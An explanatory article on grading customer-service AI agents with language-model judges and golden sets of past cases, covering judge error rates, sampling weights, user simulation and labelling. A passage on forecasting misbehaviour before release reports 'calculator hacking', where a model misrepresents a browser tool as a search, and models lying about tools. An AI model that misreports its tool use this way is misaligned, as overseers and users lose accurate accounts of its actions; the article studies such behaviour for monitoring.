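# Grading deployed AI agents with language-model judges and golden sets of past cases

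## What a judge model and a golden set do

Companies often use a judge and a golden set to measure how often their customer-facing AI agents get things right. An agent is a language model that handles a request over several steps, using tools that read or change data. For example, it might look up an order and then refund it. The judge is a second language model, prompted or trained to grade another system's output. The golden set is a fixed collection of cases with outcomes or labels that people have checked and treat as correct. The company runs the agent on the golden set, has the judge grade what the agent did, and compares some of the judge's grades with those of people. This method is fast and fairly cheap, but the judge is also a language model and makes errors of its own.

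One example is the airline support agent introduced in *τ-bench* (2024), a test suite for customer-service agents. It books, changes and cancels flights for simulated customers, and *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) prints the policy it must follow. The agent may cancel a booking if any one of these is true: the customer made it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has travel insurance and a covered reason (health or weather). But if the customer has already flown part of the trip, the agent may not cancel and must hand the conversation to a human. Before it changes anything, it must also list the details and get an explicit yes. Following the cancellation rules is up to the agent, because the booking software doesn't check them and will cancel a booking even if the customer doesn't qualify.

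Suppose a customer bought an economy ticket six days ago, without insurance, and wants to cancel because her plans have changed. None of the conditions holds, so the agent should refuse, and the booking should still stand when the conversation ends.

### Why neither string matching nor human reading is enough

A program can easily check part of this. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent writes from the state it leaves the world in. For example, an agent can tell a customer that her flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. Exact comparison works well for checking the database. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which asks AI systems to build an airline agent, counts a case as a success only if the database ends exactly as the correct actions would have left it and the agent has told the customer every required fact. A judge also scores policy compliance,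 but with a weight of zero.

Many faults don't show up in a database. An agent might correctly refuse our customer's request but then tell her that she can still add insurance to the booking. The policy forbids adding insurance after the purchase, so she has been misinformed even though her booking is in the right state. Or the agent might cancel a business-class ticket, which the policy allows, without waiting for the customer to confirm. To catch either fault, a person or a model has to read the trace, which is the full record of one case, including its messages, tool calls and tool results.

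Comparing the agent's reply with a model answer word for word doesn't work, because there are countless correct ways to refuse a cancellation. Older measures such as ROUGE and BLEU instead count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference (whatever the output is compared with, whether a model answer, a required final state, a source document or a policy). But a wrong text can score higher than a correct one. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, give the example of a summary of the Apollo 11 mission that puts the landing on Mars. It gets a higher ROUGE score than a correct summary in fresh words because it keeps most of the reference's phrasing. Similarly, "we can cancel this booking" and "we cannot cancel this booking" share most of their words but have opposite meanings. Matching can also fail on numbers. On one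 benchmark, Anthropic found a grader that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991.

People judge traces better than this, but there are not enough of them to read every one. At three minutes a trace, an airline with 5,000 support conversations a day would need 250 hours of reading daily. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, advise teams to read at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, which typically lasts two to four weeks. That is enough to learn what kinds of failure occur, but far too few to grade every version of an agent. Even so, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems and added 20 case studies, found that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) likewise found practitioners who wanted automated evaluation but relied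 heavily on human judgment. Waiting for complaints is no substitute for reading traces, because a customer whose ticket the agent wrongly cancelled and refunded has no reason to write in.

In two papers from 2023, researchers used a language model to read and score text. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and criteria, had it write its own evaluation steps, and then had it fill in a form with a score. On news summaries that people had already rated, these scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. The correlations for three versions of ROUGE were between 0.165 and 0.205.

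*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". Six models answered the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, and both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85% of first-turn judgments, while two people agreed with each other on 81%. Counting ties lowers these figures to 66% and 63%. A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how a reference solution can help a judge. When grading answers to ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out beforehand. The paper also documented several biases, which are discussed in "How stable and how biased a judge's verdicts are".

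Both papers tested judge models from early 2023 on summaries and chat answers. A judge from late 2026 understands text much better, but its task at the airline is different. It has to check a sequence of tool calls against a policy, and there is usually a right answer.

### The two jobs of a golden set

A golden set supplies cases to run the agent on. Each case contains what the customer wants, the starting state of the database, and the outcome people have agreed on. For the economy ticket, that outcome is a refusal and an unchanged booking. None of this depends on a particular agent, so the airline can rerun the case on every new version.

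A golden set also supplies labelled outputs for testing the judge. Each is a finished trace with a person's verdict attached, and testers check whether the judge reaches the same verdict. Outputs that both people and the judge have graded form a calibration set, which testers use to measure the judge's error rates.

The golden set and the calibration set are easy to confuse because the same past conversation can be used in both. But a label applies only to the trace it was written for. When the airline replaces its agent, last month's labelled traces can still be used to test the judge, but not to evaluate the new agent. The calibration set also needs more violations than ordinary cases produce. An agent that complies 98% of the time produces about four violations in 200 ordinary cases, too few to test whether the judge detects them. The calibration set's bad traces have to come from elsewhere,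 such as older versions of the agent or known incidents.

The airline takes the economy-ticket case from its records, removes the personal data, and has someone who knows the policy write down the right outcome. The test system loads a fresh copy of the booking database. Another language model plays the customer, with instructions about what she wants and knows, as in the airline tests of Barres and colleagues. The agent talks to her, looks up the booking, and cancels or refuses. A program compares the final database with the expected one. The judge then receives the trace, the policy and a rubric, which is the set of written criteria that a judge or human annotator uses to grade. One criterion might be that a trace fails if the agent cancelled a booking that met none of the four conditions. The judge returns a pass or a fail, with a reason. People grade a sample of the same traces without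 seeing the judge's verdicts, and comparing the two sets of grades shows how far to trust the judge on the remaining traces. The agent's score is the share of cases that pass.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes such a loop at the financial company Nubank. For an agent that answers customers who ask where their new card is, three operations analysts labelled each item from past support conversations, and the team used the majority label. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, answered five separate questions, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data. Each question had between 90 and 888 labelled items, and the team kept 30% of the items back for a final test of the judge. The team then used the judge's scores to drop weak versions of the agent before trying the others on live customers.

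### Two hundred labelled traces

To see how good a judge has to be, suppose the airline's staff have labelled 200 traces and the judge has graded the same 200.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say compliant | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| People say violating | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of traces on which the judge and the people give the same verdict:

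(152 + 24) / 200 = 0.88

A manager who saw only this agreement rate might deploy the judge, even though it passed 16 of the 40 violations. Compliant traces outnumber violating ones four to one, so the rate mostly reflects how the judge handles compliant traces. A program that passed every trace without reading it would reach an agreement rate of 0.80.

Real judge models have done worse than a program that always gives the more common answer. One of the Nubank questions had 90 labelled items, about 22% of them in the smaller class, so such a program would have been right 77.78% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini, with a short handwritten prompt, was right 68.88% of the time.

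The remedy is to look at each row of the table separately. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge passes, and specificity the share of unacceptable outputs that it fails:

sensitivity = 152 / 160 = 0.95

specificity = 24 / 40 = 0.60

Acceptable is the positive class here, whereas in medicine a positive test usually means that something is wrong. The 8 compliant traces that the judge failed are false fails, and the 16 violations that it passed are false passes. A false fail wastes a reviewer's time, while a false pass lets the airline believe that its agent follows the policy when it does not.

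*CI-Work* (2026), which tests whether workplace agents leak sensitive information, has a judge with almost the same profile. Three people checked whether an agent's final action had used each sensitive item, and the judge matched their majority verdict in 88.0% of instances. Of its 43 errors, 38 were missed uses of sensitive information and 5 were false alarms. The paper describes the missed cases as a small amount, about 10%, but that is their share of all the items checked. Their share of the items that the agents had actually used must be larger. The paper's practical conclusion, that its measured leakage rates are a lower bound, is right.

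Two further statistics compress the table into one number. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.88, and p_e is the agreement that would arise if both sides kept their own pass rates but handed out verdicts at random. People pass 0.80 of the traces and the judge passes 0.84. Both would pass a trace by luck with probability 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.672, and both would fail it with probability 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.032, so p_e is 0.704. Then

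kappa = (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The program that passes everything gets 0, despite its 80% agreement. Gupta and colleagues saw the same effect when comparing two models instead of a model and a person. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini gave every item the same verdict, and its kappa with GPT-4.1 was exactly zero.

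Youden's J is simpler:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55

At 0 the judge's verdict carries no information, because the judge passes good and bad traces equally often. J also has a concrete meaning for anyone who compares two versions of an agent: it is the fraction of a real change that shows up in the judge's pass rate. If true compliance rises from 80% to 90%, this judge's pass rate goes from 84% to 89.5%, and a gain of ten points looks like one of five and a half. ("Correcting a judge's pass rate for its errors" shows how to undo the distortion.)

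Unlike J, kappa depends on the share of traces that violate the policy. If the agent improves until only 5% of its traces are violations, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, raw agreement rises to 0.93, kappa falls to 0.44, and J stays at 0.55. The judge still misses two violations in five. High agreement on a good agent's traces is therefore weak evidence that the judge detects violations reliably, and a kappa measured on one collection of traces does not apply to another with a different share of violations.

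Much newer models show the same pattern on a different task. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could replace people in checking BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be better English than the other. The models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, and a panel of models flagged only 1.7%. Six of the seven automatic checkers scored below a single human judge on F1, which combines the share of faulty pairs a checker finds with the share of its flags that are right. The best checker, which used Gemini 3.8 Flash, did as well as one human judge but not as well as three.

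## Choosing past cases and running the agent on them again

A pass rate on a golden set describes the airline's real customers only if the airline knows how each case got into the set. The simplest method is to draw conversations at random from the log, giving each the same chance. The sample then differs from the whole log only by luck, and a larger sample leaves less to luck. Rudd and colleagues give the usual formula for the number of cases:

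n = z² × m(1 − m) / ε²

Here m is the expected pass rate, ε is the margin of error, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). An agent expected to pass about 80% of cases needs a golden set of 246 cases for a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Random sampling works badly for rare requests. If 4% of conversations are about cancellations, a random sample of 400 will contain only about 16 of those. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls for a separate sampling design to measure how often rare failures occur.

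### Stratified samples and their weights

One such design is stratified sampling. The airline divides its log into groups, or strata, and decides how many cases to draw at random from each. Suppose it draws 400 cases from a month of 150,000 conversations and runs the agent on them.

| Type of request | Conversations in the log | Cases in the sample | Passes | Conversations per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
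| Questions and new bookings | 120,000 | 200 | 190 (95%) | 600 |
| Changes | 24,000 | 100 | 85 (85%) | 240 |
| Cancellations | 6,000 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 60 |

The agent passed 335 of the 400 cases, or 84%. That figure is too low as an estimate for the month, because cancellations make up a quarter of the sample but only 4% of the log. To correct it, the airline counts each case as many times as the number of conversations it stands for:

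(190 × 600 + 85 × 240 + 60 × 60) / 150,000 = 0.92

Each case's weight is the inverse of its chance of selection. Statisticians call an estimate that uses these weights a Horvitz-Thompson estimate, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses one to measure a model's average loss from a small number of labels.

In this example, the standard error of the overall score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1.4 percentage points with or without stratifying. But stratifying raises the number of cancellation cases from 16 to 100, which reduces the standard error of the cancellation score from 12 points to 5.

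Neyman allocation makes the overall score as precise as possible by drawing from each group in proportion to the group's size multiplied by the spread (standard deviation) of its results. Here it would draw 278, 91 and 31 cases. An airline that worries about wrongful refunds should draw more cancellations than that and accept a slightly less precise overall score. The rule also requires knowing the spread before anyone has graded the cases. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes estimating it as the labels come in. Guessing it from a judge's scores is risky. In one example from *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), an automatic judge gave one group nearly perfect scores, so the rule cut that group's share from 25 human labels to five, even though the group still contributed a lot of uncertainty.

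### Adding past failures

Teams also add failures on purpose. hamel.dev's *How many examples do I need for an eval?* recommends starting a reusable set with failures that reviewers have found and adding new ones as people confirm them. Such a set often grows to 100 cases or more. To find rare failures, hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* suggests searching for signals such as retries, unusually long traces or a particular sequence of tool calls. It also advises keeping some random traces in every batch, because they can reveal failures that the signals miss.

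Nobody knows how likely each of these cases was to be selected, so the airline can't weight their results to estimate the pass rate for the whole log. It should report their pass rate separately. It should also rerun the old agent on these cases before crediting the new one with an improvement, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. If the old agent fails a case half the time, the case may enter the set after a failed run, and the same agent may pass it on the next.

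### Conversations that the sample misses

Rudd and colleagues warn that customer feedback, as a source of cases, over-represents bad experiences. Suppose 10% of customers are dissatisfied, and 20% of them leave feedback, compared with 2% of satisfied customers. Dissatisfied customers then write 53% of the feedback, which makes the dissatisfaction rate look about five times higher than it is.

Conversations without a recorded outcome tend to get left out. In *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction*, Zhao and Jiang (2026) used logs from a sales assistant and labelled each answer as resolved or unresolved according to what the user did next. They left out conversations that ended in ambiguous silence, and acknowledge that some of those users may have been dissatisfied. A customer who closes the airline's chat may have got her answer, or she may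 have given up and phoned. People can still grade such a trace against the policy, so the airline doesn't need to drop it.

Escalated conversations are harder for the agent than the rest. Nubank's agent escalates when a request falls outside its routines, when it can't retrieve the data, or when it has low confidence in its answer. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise its agent's satisfaction score by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to humans. A golden set that contains only the conversations the agent finished would therefore be too easy, and it would be least useful for testing a new agent that is supposed to escalate less. The airline should sample from all conversations that began with the agent, no matter who finished them.

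Bousetouane (2026) notes in *Human-on-the-Bridge* that logs may contain too few rare but critical cases and can't cover situations that have not yet occurred. People have to write those cases by hand, even when the log is complete.

### Dates, leaks and changed policies

The airline needs separate cases for developing and testing the agent, and splitting them by date is safer than splitting them at random. When a storm closes an airport, hundreds of customers write about the same flights, and a random split puts near copies of one conversation in both sets. Developers avoid most of this overlap if they work with cases up to September and test on cases from October. The test also resembles real use, because a deployed agent only handles conversations that happen after it was developed.

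Test cases can leak in other ways. A developer might paste a failed test case into the agent's prompt as an example, or the agent's search tool might find the old ticket and its resolution. The model's training data may also contain the case. Rudd and colleagues advise using a private test set from after the training cutoff. They also suggest checking whether the model can reproduce the rest of a test case from its beginning. For public tests, the risk of leakage affects which models researchers can use. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, built their agent on GPT-4o partly because it came out a month before *τ-bench*, the source of their tasks.

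The right outcome for a case also depends on the policy in force at the time. Suppose the airline shortens its free cancellation period from 24 hours to 12. For a customer who cancelled after 18 hours, the right outcome changes from a refund to a refusal. If the old label stays, an agent that follows the new policy will fail the case, so the airline can relabel the case or retire it. Each case should record its policy version. It also needs its own date and time, because a test system that uses today's clock would place every old booking outside the cancellation period.

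Removing personal data can damage a case in similar ways. Gupta and colleagues describe software that removes or masks direct identifiers and redacts sensitive financial fields before anyone builds a dataset. For an agent test, the replacements have to be consistent. If the customer's booking number changes in her message but not in the database, the agent can't find her booking. Deleting dates makes the 24-hour rule impossible to apply, but moving them all by the same number of days preserves the gap between purchase and cancellation.

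### Why a recorded customer cannot answer a new agent

Suppose the old agent asked our economy-ticket customer for her booking number, and she sent it. The new agent finds the booking by itself and asks why she wants to cancel. The next message in the log is her booking number, which doesn't answer that question, so the recording no longer fits the conversation from this point on.

Zhao and Jiang state the problem formally. Let X be everything before the agent's answer, A the answer in the log, and Y the user's reaction, which is 1 if the issue was resolved and 0 if not. For a different answer A′, in general,

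p(Y | X, A) ≠ p(Y | X, A′)

The log contains the reaction to A only, so it can't provide an unbiased score for an agent that answers A′.

Statisticians can sometimes get around this by reweighting the log, a method called off-policy evaluation. If the new agent would make a recorded choice twice as often as the old one did, that turn counts double. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies this to an assistant's choice of tool and style, but does not claim to estimate a policy's long-run value without bias. The method also requires that the old agent sometimes made different choices in similar situations. If it always refused a certain request, the log can't show what happens when an agent agrees. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to agents, notes that such methods use logs with randomised choices, which its own logs lacked.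 Ordinary support logs usually lack them too.

### Grading only the next turn

One solution is to stop before the customer has to react. The tester keeps the real conversation up to one of her messages and has the new agent write the next turn. OpenAI tested this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The researchers sampled user messages uniformly, regenerated the answers with newer GPT-5-series models, and had a GPT-5 grader look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each model's release, they ran the same grader on its real traffic.

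The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming the rates would not change. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2.

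Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. These differences matter for an agent because its next turn may include several tool calls. Letting an untested agent act on live bookings is too dangerous, so the tools have to be simulated. In a separate experiment with 120,000 coding traces from its own staff, OpenAI used a second language model to simulate tools. When that model could also consult the original trace, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only network services, another model could hardly tell the simulated traces from real ones. It picked the simulated trace as the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources.

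Older conversations also give less accurate forecasts. When OpenAI repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports far larger errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour closest to agent work, such as lying about tools. An airline therefore has good reason to keep replacing old cases with recent ones.

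Next-turn grading keeps the customer's real words, so it works well for finding faults that show up in a single answer. In our customer's case, it can show whether the agent refuses to cancel at a given point, but not whether it still refuses after she has asked three more times. The old agent also wrote the earlier turns, so the new one may inherit a mistake it would never have made. And because the sample consists of turns, a long conversation counts more than a short one. OpenAI saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but it wanted to forecast how often misbehaviour occurs, while the airline wants to know whether the whole case ended correctly.

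### Restoring the starting state and simulating the customer

To test a whole conversation, the airline can restore the starting state and simulate the customer, as in the earlier economy-ticket example. The log supplies her goal and what she knows, but it will have gaps. If the old agent never asked about travel insurance, the log may not show whether she had it. If the simulator then makes up an insurance policy and a reason it covers, the correct outcome changes from a refusal to a refund. Whoever prepares the case has to settle such facts in advance.

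This method shows whether the agent reaches the right final state over many turns. Its weakness is that simulated customers can behave differently from real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from *τ-bench*, then gave the same role to 31 language models. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People gave the agent less help. They kept 29.0% of their messages short, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, which was polite about three times as often. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, a prompt based on these findings made GPT-5-mini more human in some ways but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People scored 92.7.

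The choice of simulator also changes the result. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the same GPT-4o agent and changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had passed in three of five simulated runs, and in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had failed in all five. Part of the difference between zero and 30.8% is to be expected, since an agent with a one-in-five chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

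The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulation was also less accurate for the first group. Testing with a single simulated customer would have missed this difference. Participants in both studies were playing a role, so neither study shows how customers behave when their own money is at stake.

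A test can also combine a real or saved opening with a simulated ending. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the shared beginning of a simulated conversation, such as the greeting and identity check, and runs several continuations from the point where the agent's decisions begin to differ. This avoids generating the same opening many times, but the customer's later messages are still simulated.

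### Grading traces that already exist

The airline can also grade the old agent's trace as it is, where the customer and the agent were responding to each other and the tools returned real results. The trace is the best evidence of how the deployed agent treated its customers, but the grades don't apply to a new agent.

One exception is a change that stops the agent early, such as a rule that the agent must stop and call a human after two failed tool calls. The airline can work out when this rule would have applied, because everything before the stop is already in the log, but it can't tell what the human would have done next. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way once the rule exists. *agent-risk* found that an agent told about such a checkpoint in its prompt aborted more often than the rate calculated from the old logs. When the checkpoint was unannounced, the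 results were compatible with the prediction.

Zhao and Jiang use existing traces to train a set of written instructions for predicting whether a user will accept the answer in the log. The predictions were right more than 75% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of resolved and unresolved cases. The instructions can help developers improve the agent, but Zhao and Jiang caution that a new agent may give answers unlike those in the log, and nobody has checked the predictions on such answers.

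### Real and simulated customers at Nubank

In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones at Nubank. They used half of 8,000 real conversations with the card-delivery agent to set up the simulator, Snowglobe, and the other half as test conversations, 1,000 for each of four deployed versions of the agent. Snowglobe then produced 250 conversations per version. It invented customers with goals and ways of speaking rather than replaying individual cases, and it simulated the results of the agent's tool calls, keeping them consistent within each conversation.

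The simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and sent a median of six messages instead of three. About a quarter of real conversations had only one customer message. Seven experts looked at 50 real and 50 simulated conversations, without the tool calls, and correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones.

The team also had GPT-4.1-mini grade both groups on the five questions from Nubank's earlier work. The table shows the average failure rates.

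| Agent version | Real conversations | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The paper calls the correlation of 0.74 high, but it is calculated from only four versions. Under the usual assumptions, four unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The sizes of the simulated differences are also unreliable. From version 1 to version 2, the failure rate rose by 3 points with real customers but by 22 points in the simulation.

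A strong model with a simple prompt did worse. When GPT-5.6 Sol simulated both the customer and the tools without Snowglobe's planning, version 4 ranked last of the four versions, although it ranked first with real customers.

Alcobaça and colleagues use simulation to decide which versions deserve a live test, and large differences between versions may be enough for that choice. But the simulator generates made-up results for tools that change data, so a version can pass the screening and still fail with the real booking or card system. "From golden-set scores to release decisions" covers the live results.

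## Establishing the right outcome for each case

However the airline reruns a case, it needs to know how the case should have ended to grade the result. It can get that outcome from the log, later events, an expert, or a description of what the booking database should contain afterwards. These options differ in cost and in the errors they introduce into the golden set.

| Known outcome | Cost | What it gets wrong |
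|---|---|---|
| What the human agent did at the time | Almost nothing, because it is in the log | Includes mistakes, favours and unwritten habits |
| What happened later, such as a reversed refund or an upheld complaint | Little work, but weeks or months of waiting | Covers only cases that someone challenged |
| An expert's fresh label | A few minutes of skilled work per trace | Experts disagree, and the label fits one trace only |
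| A required final database state | Careful work once per case, then nothing per run | Ignores what the agent told the customer |
| Whether any change should occur | One yes or no per case | Accepts the wrong change |

### Past decisions and later events

Suppose a human agent once handled our economy-ticket customer, felt sorry for her and refunded the ticket. If the airline treats that refund as the right outcome, an AI agent that correctly refuses will fail the case. The human may also have had a supervisor's permission that the log doesn't show. Because a past decision records what staff did, it is a reasonable first draft of a label, but someone has to check it against the policy in force that day.

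Sometimes the policy document itself needs correcting. Audits of *τ-bench* found expected outcomes that contradict its written policy, and *PolicyBank* (2026) treats these outcomes as evidence of an intended policy that nobody wrote down. An airline might likewise discover that its staff always waive the cancellation rules when there has been a death in the customer's family. But in a log, a widespread mistake looks the same as an unwritten rule, so the person responsible for the policy has to decide which it is.

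An upheld complaint is better evidence of the right outcome than the original decision, because a second person has looked at the case. But complaints mostly reveal wrongful refusals. Reversed refunds reveal wrongful approvals, but only where somebody audits refunds. The airline may also uphold a complaint out of goodwill, or because of a later event, such as the flight being cancelled a week after the conversation. The agent couldn't have known about that event, so the label should be based on the facts at the time of the conversation.

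### Checking the final state of the database

For the economy ticket, the required final state is an unchanged booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) favours this kind of criterion because it is deterministic and removes subjectivity from the grading. Checking the database against the required state is mechanical, but a person still had to read the policy and decide what the database should contain. Any misreading affects the grading of every run of the case.

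When the right outcome is a refusal, an agent can also pass by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks in *τ-bench*. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes only 5 of the 115 retail tasks. The airline can run a do-nothing agent to see how many of its own cases have this weakness, and then add to those cases facts that the agent must tell the customer.

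The expected state can also become wrong during a run if the simulated customer departs from her instructions. If she asks for an extra bag that isn't in them, and the agent correctly adds it, the database will no longer match the expected state. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, uses a judge to look for such departures, including ending the call too early or withholding information the agent needs. The airline should repeat these runs instead of counting them as failures.

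*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested a much simpler check, which recorded only whether a task called for a change to the data and whether a change occurred. Over 2,160 runs of agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, this check gave the same verdict as *τ²-Bench*'s full scoring 76.1% of the time. It doesn't distinguish cancelling the right booking from cancelling the wrong one. People who labelled 120 of the runs found 53 with a wrong decision about changing data. This check caught 24 of these, and the full scoring caught 40.

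The bit did catch all 11 changes the study classed as forbidden. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the study counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for no change, which is what the bit tests. Im suggests a company could set the bit once for each type of request. That wouldn't work for cancellations at our airline, where the right answer depends on the ticket, so the bit would have to be set for each case.

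### Labelling traces, step by step

An expert has to label faults in what the agent says or in the order in which it acts. Labeling starts with a written rubric, whose questions should be narrow enough for two people to answer the same way. "Did the agent get an explicit yes before changing the booking?" meets that standard, but "Did the agent follow the policy?" is too broad. The rubric also needs rules for borderline cases, such as whether a trace fails when the agent promises a refund by mistake and corrects itself two messages later.

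Annotators should point to the message or tool call that supports each label, so that when two of them disagree, they can look at the same line of the trace. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a protocol for labelling the traces of tool-using agents, ties every label to such an event and freezes the definitions before the final labelling.

Each annotator receives the trace with its tool results, the booking's details and the policy version that applied. The airline hides the judge's verdict, the agent's version, the original human decision and the other annotator's labels. An annotator who knows that the judge passed a trace may be more likely to pass it too, which would inflate the measured agreement between the judge and people.

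Two annotators label the same traces independently, and the airline computes their agreement for each criterion. If it is low, they meet to work out why. One of them may have overlooked a tool result, or the rubric may not cover the situation. They revise the rubric and label again, preferably on new traces, because they will remember their decisions on the old ones. Agreement can still be low after a revision. After Im's two annotators clarified their criterion for policy compliance, their raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa was only 0.31.

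In the last step, adjudication, someone settles the remaining disagreements and writes down a reason for each. *OpenClawBench* (2026), which covers faults in AI agents' traces, gives an idea of the work involved. Two annotators agreed on whether a trace was faulty in 118 of 140 cases (84.3%). Including disagreements about the type of fault, 26 cases needed a decision. The written rules for borderline cases settled 18 of them, and one of the two annotators decided the other eight after review, though a third person would have been more independent. Taking the majority label of three people, as Nubank did, is quicker but leaves no record of why the outvoted person disagreed.

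The airline should keep the original labels as well as the final ones, since the original labels show which criteria people find hard. High agreement does not prove that the labels are right, as *Canonical Procedural Actions* also warns. Two annotators who learned the policy from the same faulty summary can agree on the wrong label.

### When the policy allows more than one answer

Our airline lets customers cancel business-class tickets. Suppose a customer bought an economy ticket, later upgraded it to business class and now wants to cancel. The policy doesn't specify whether the class at purchase or the current class counts, so two careful experts can give opposite labels.

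In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) found this gap and 16 others in the policies of *τ²-Bench*. Fifteen of the 17 were in the airline policy. Cao found all of them by reading the policies before looking at any traces. The audit involves checking whether each clause covers the situation, handles edge cases and combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on unstated assumptions. An airline can audit its own policy this way before it pays anyone to label cases.

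Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on such a gap. In one, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel her booking. The policy lets the agent offer compensation after "changing or cancelling the reservation". Agents took this to mean that she had to change or cancel first, but the expected outcome was to compensate her anyway. None of 12 runs with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 passed.

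Removing the seven tasks raised GPT-5's success rate from 60.0% to 64.5%, but the other two models' rates by less than one point each. Ambiguous labels can therefore distort comparisons between agents as well as lower their scores. Part of the increase may come from how Cao chose the tasks, since each of the seven had at least one failed run.

The airline has three ways to deal with such a case. One is to leave the disagreement unresolved and accept either outcome. This suits questions where reasonable people will continue to disagree, such as whether a reply was warm enough. Forcing a single label on these questions can lead a company to pick the wrong judge. In the experiments of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the judge chosen using the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen using a method that allowed for several correct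 ratings.

Narrowing the criterion works better when money is at stake. The person responsible for the policy adds a sentence, for example that the ticket class at purchase determines whether the flight can be changed, and annotators relabel every case it affects. Fixing cases one at a time risks making them inconsistent. A later release, *τ³-bench*, revised all seven of Cao's tasks but left the policy as it was. Two of the tasks depend on whether a customer may upgrade a basic economy ticket, which doesn't allow flight changes, and then change the flight. According to Cao, the release permits this in one task and refuses it in the other.

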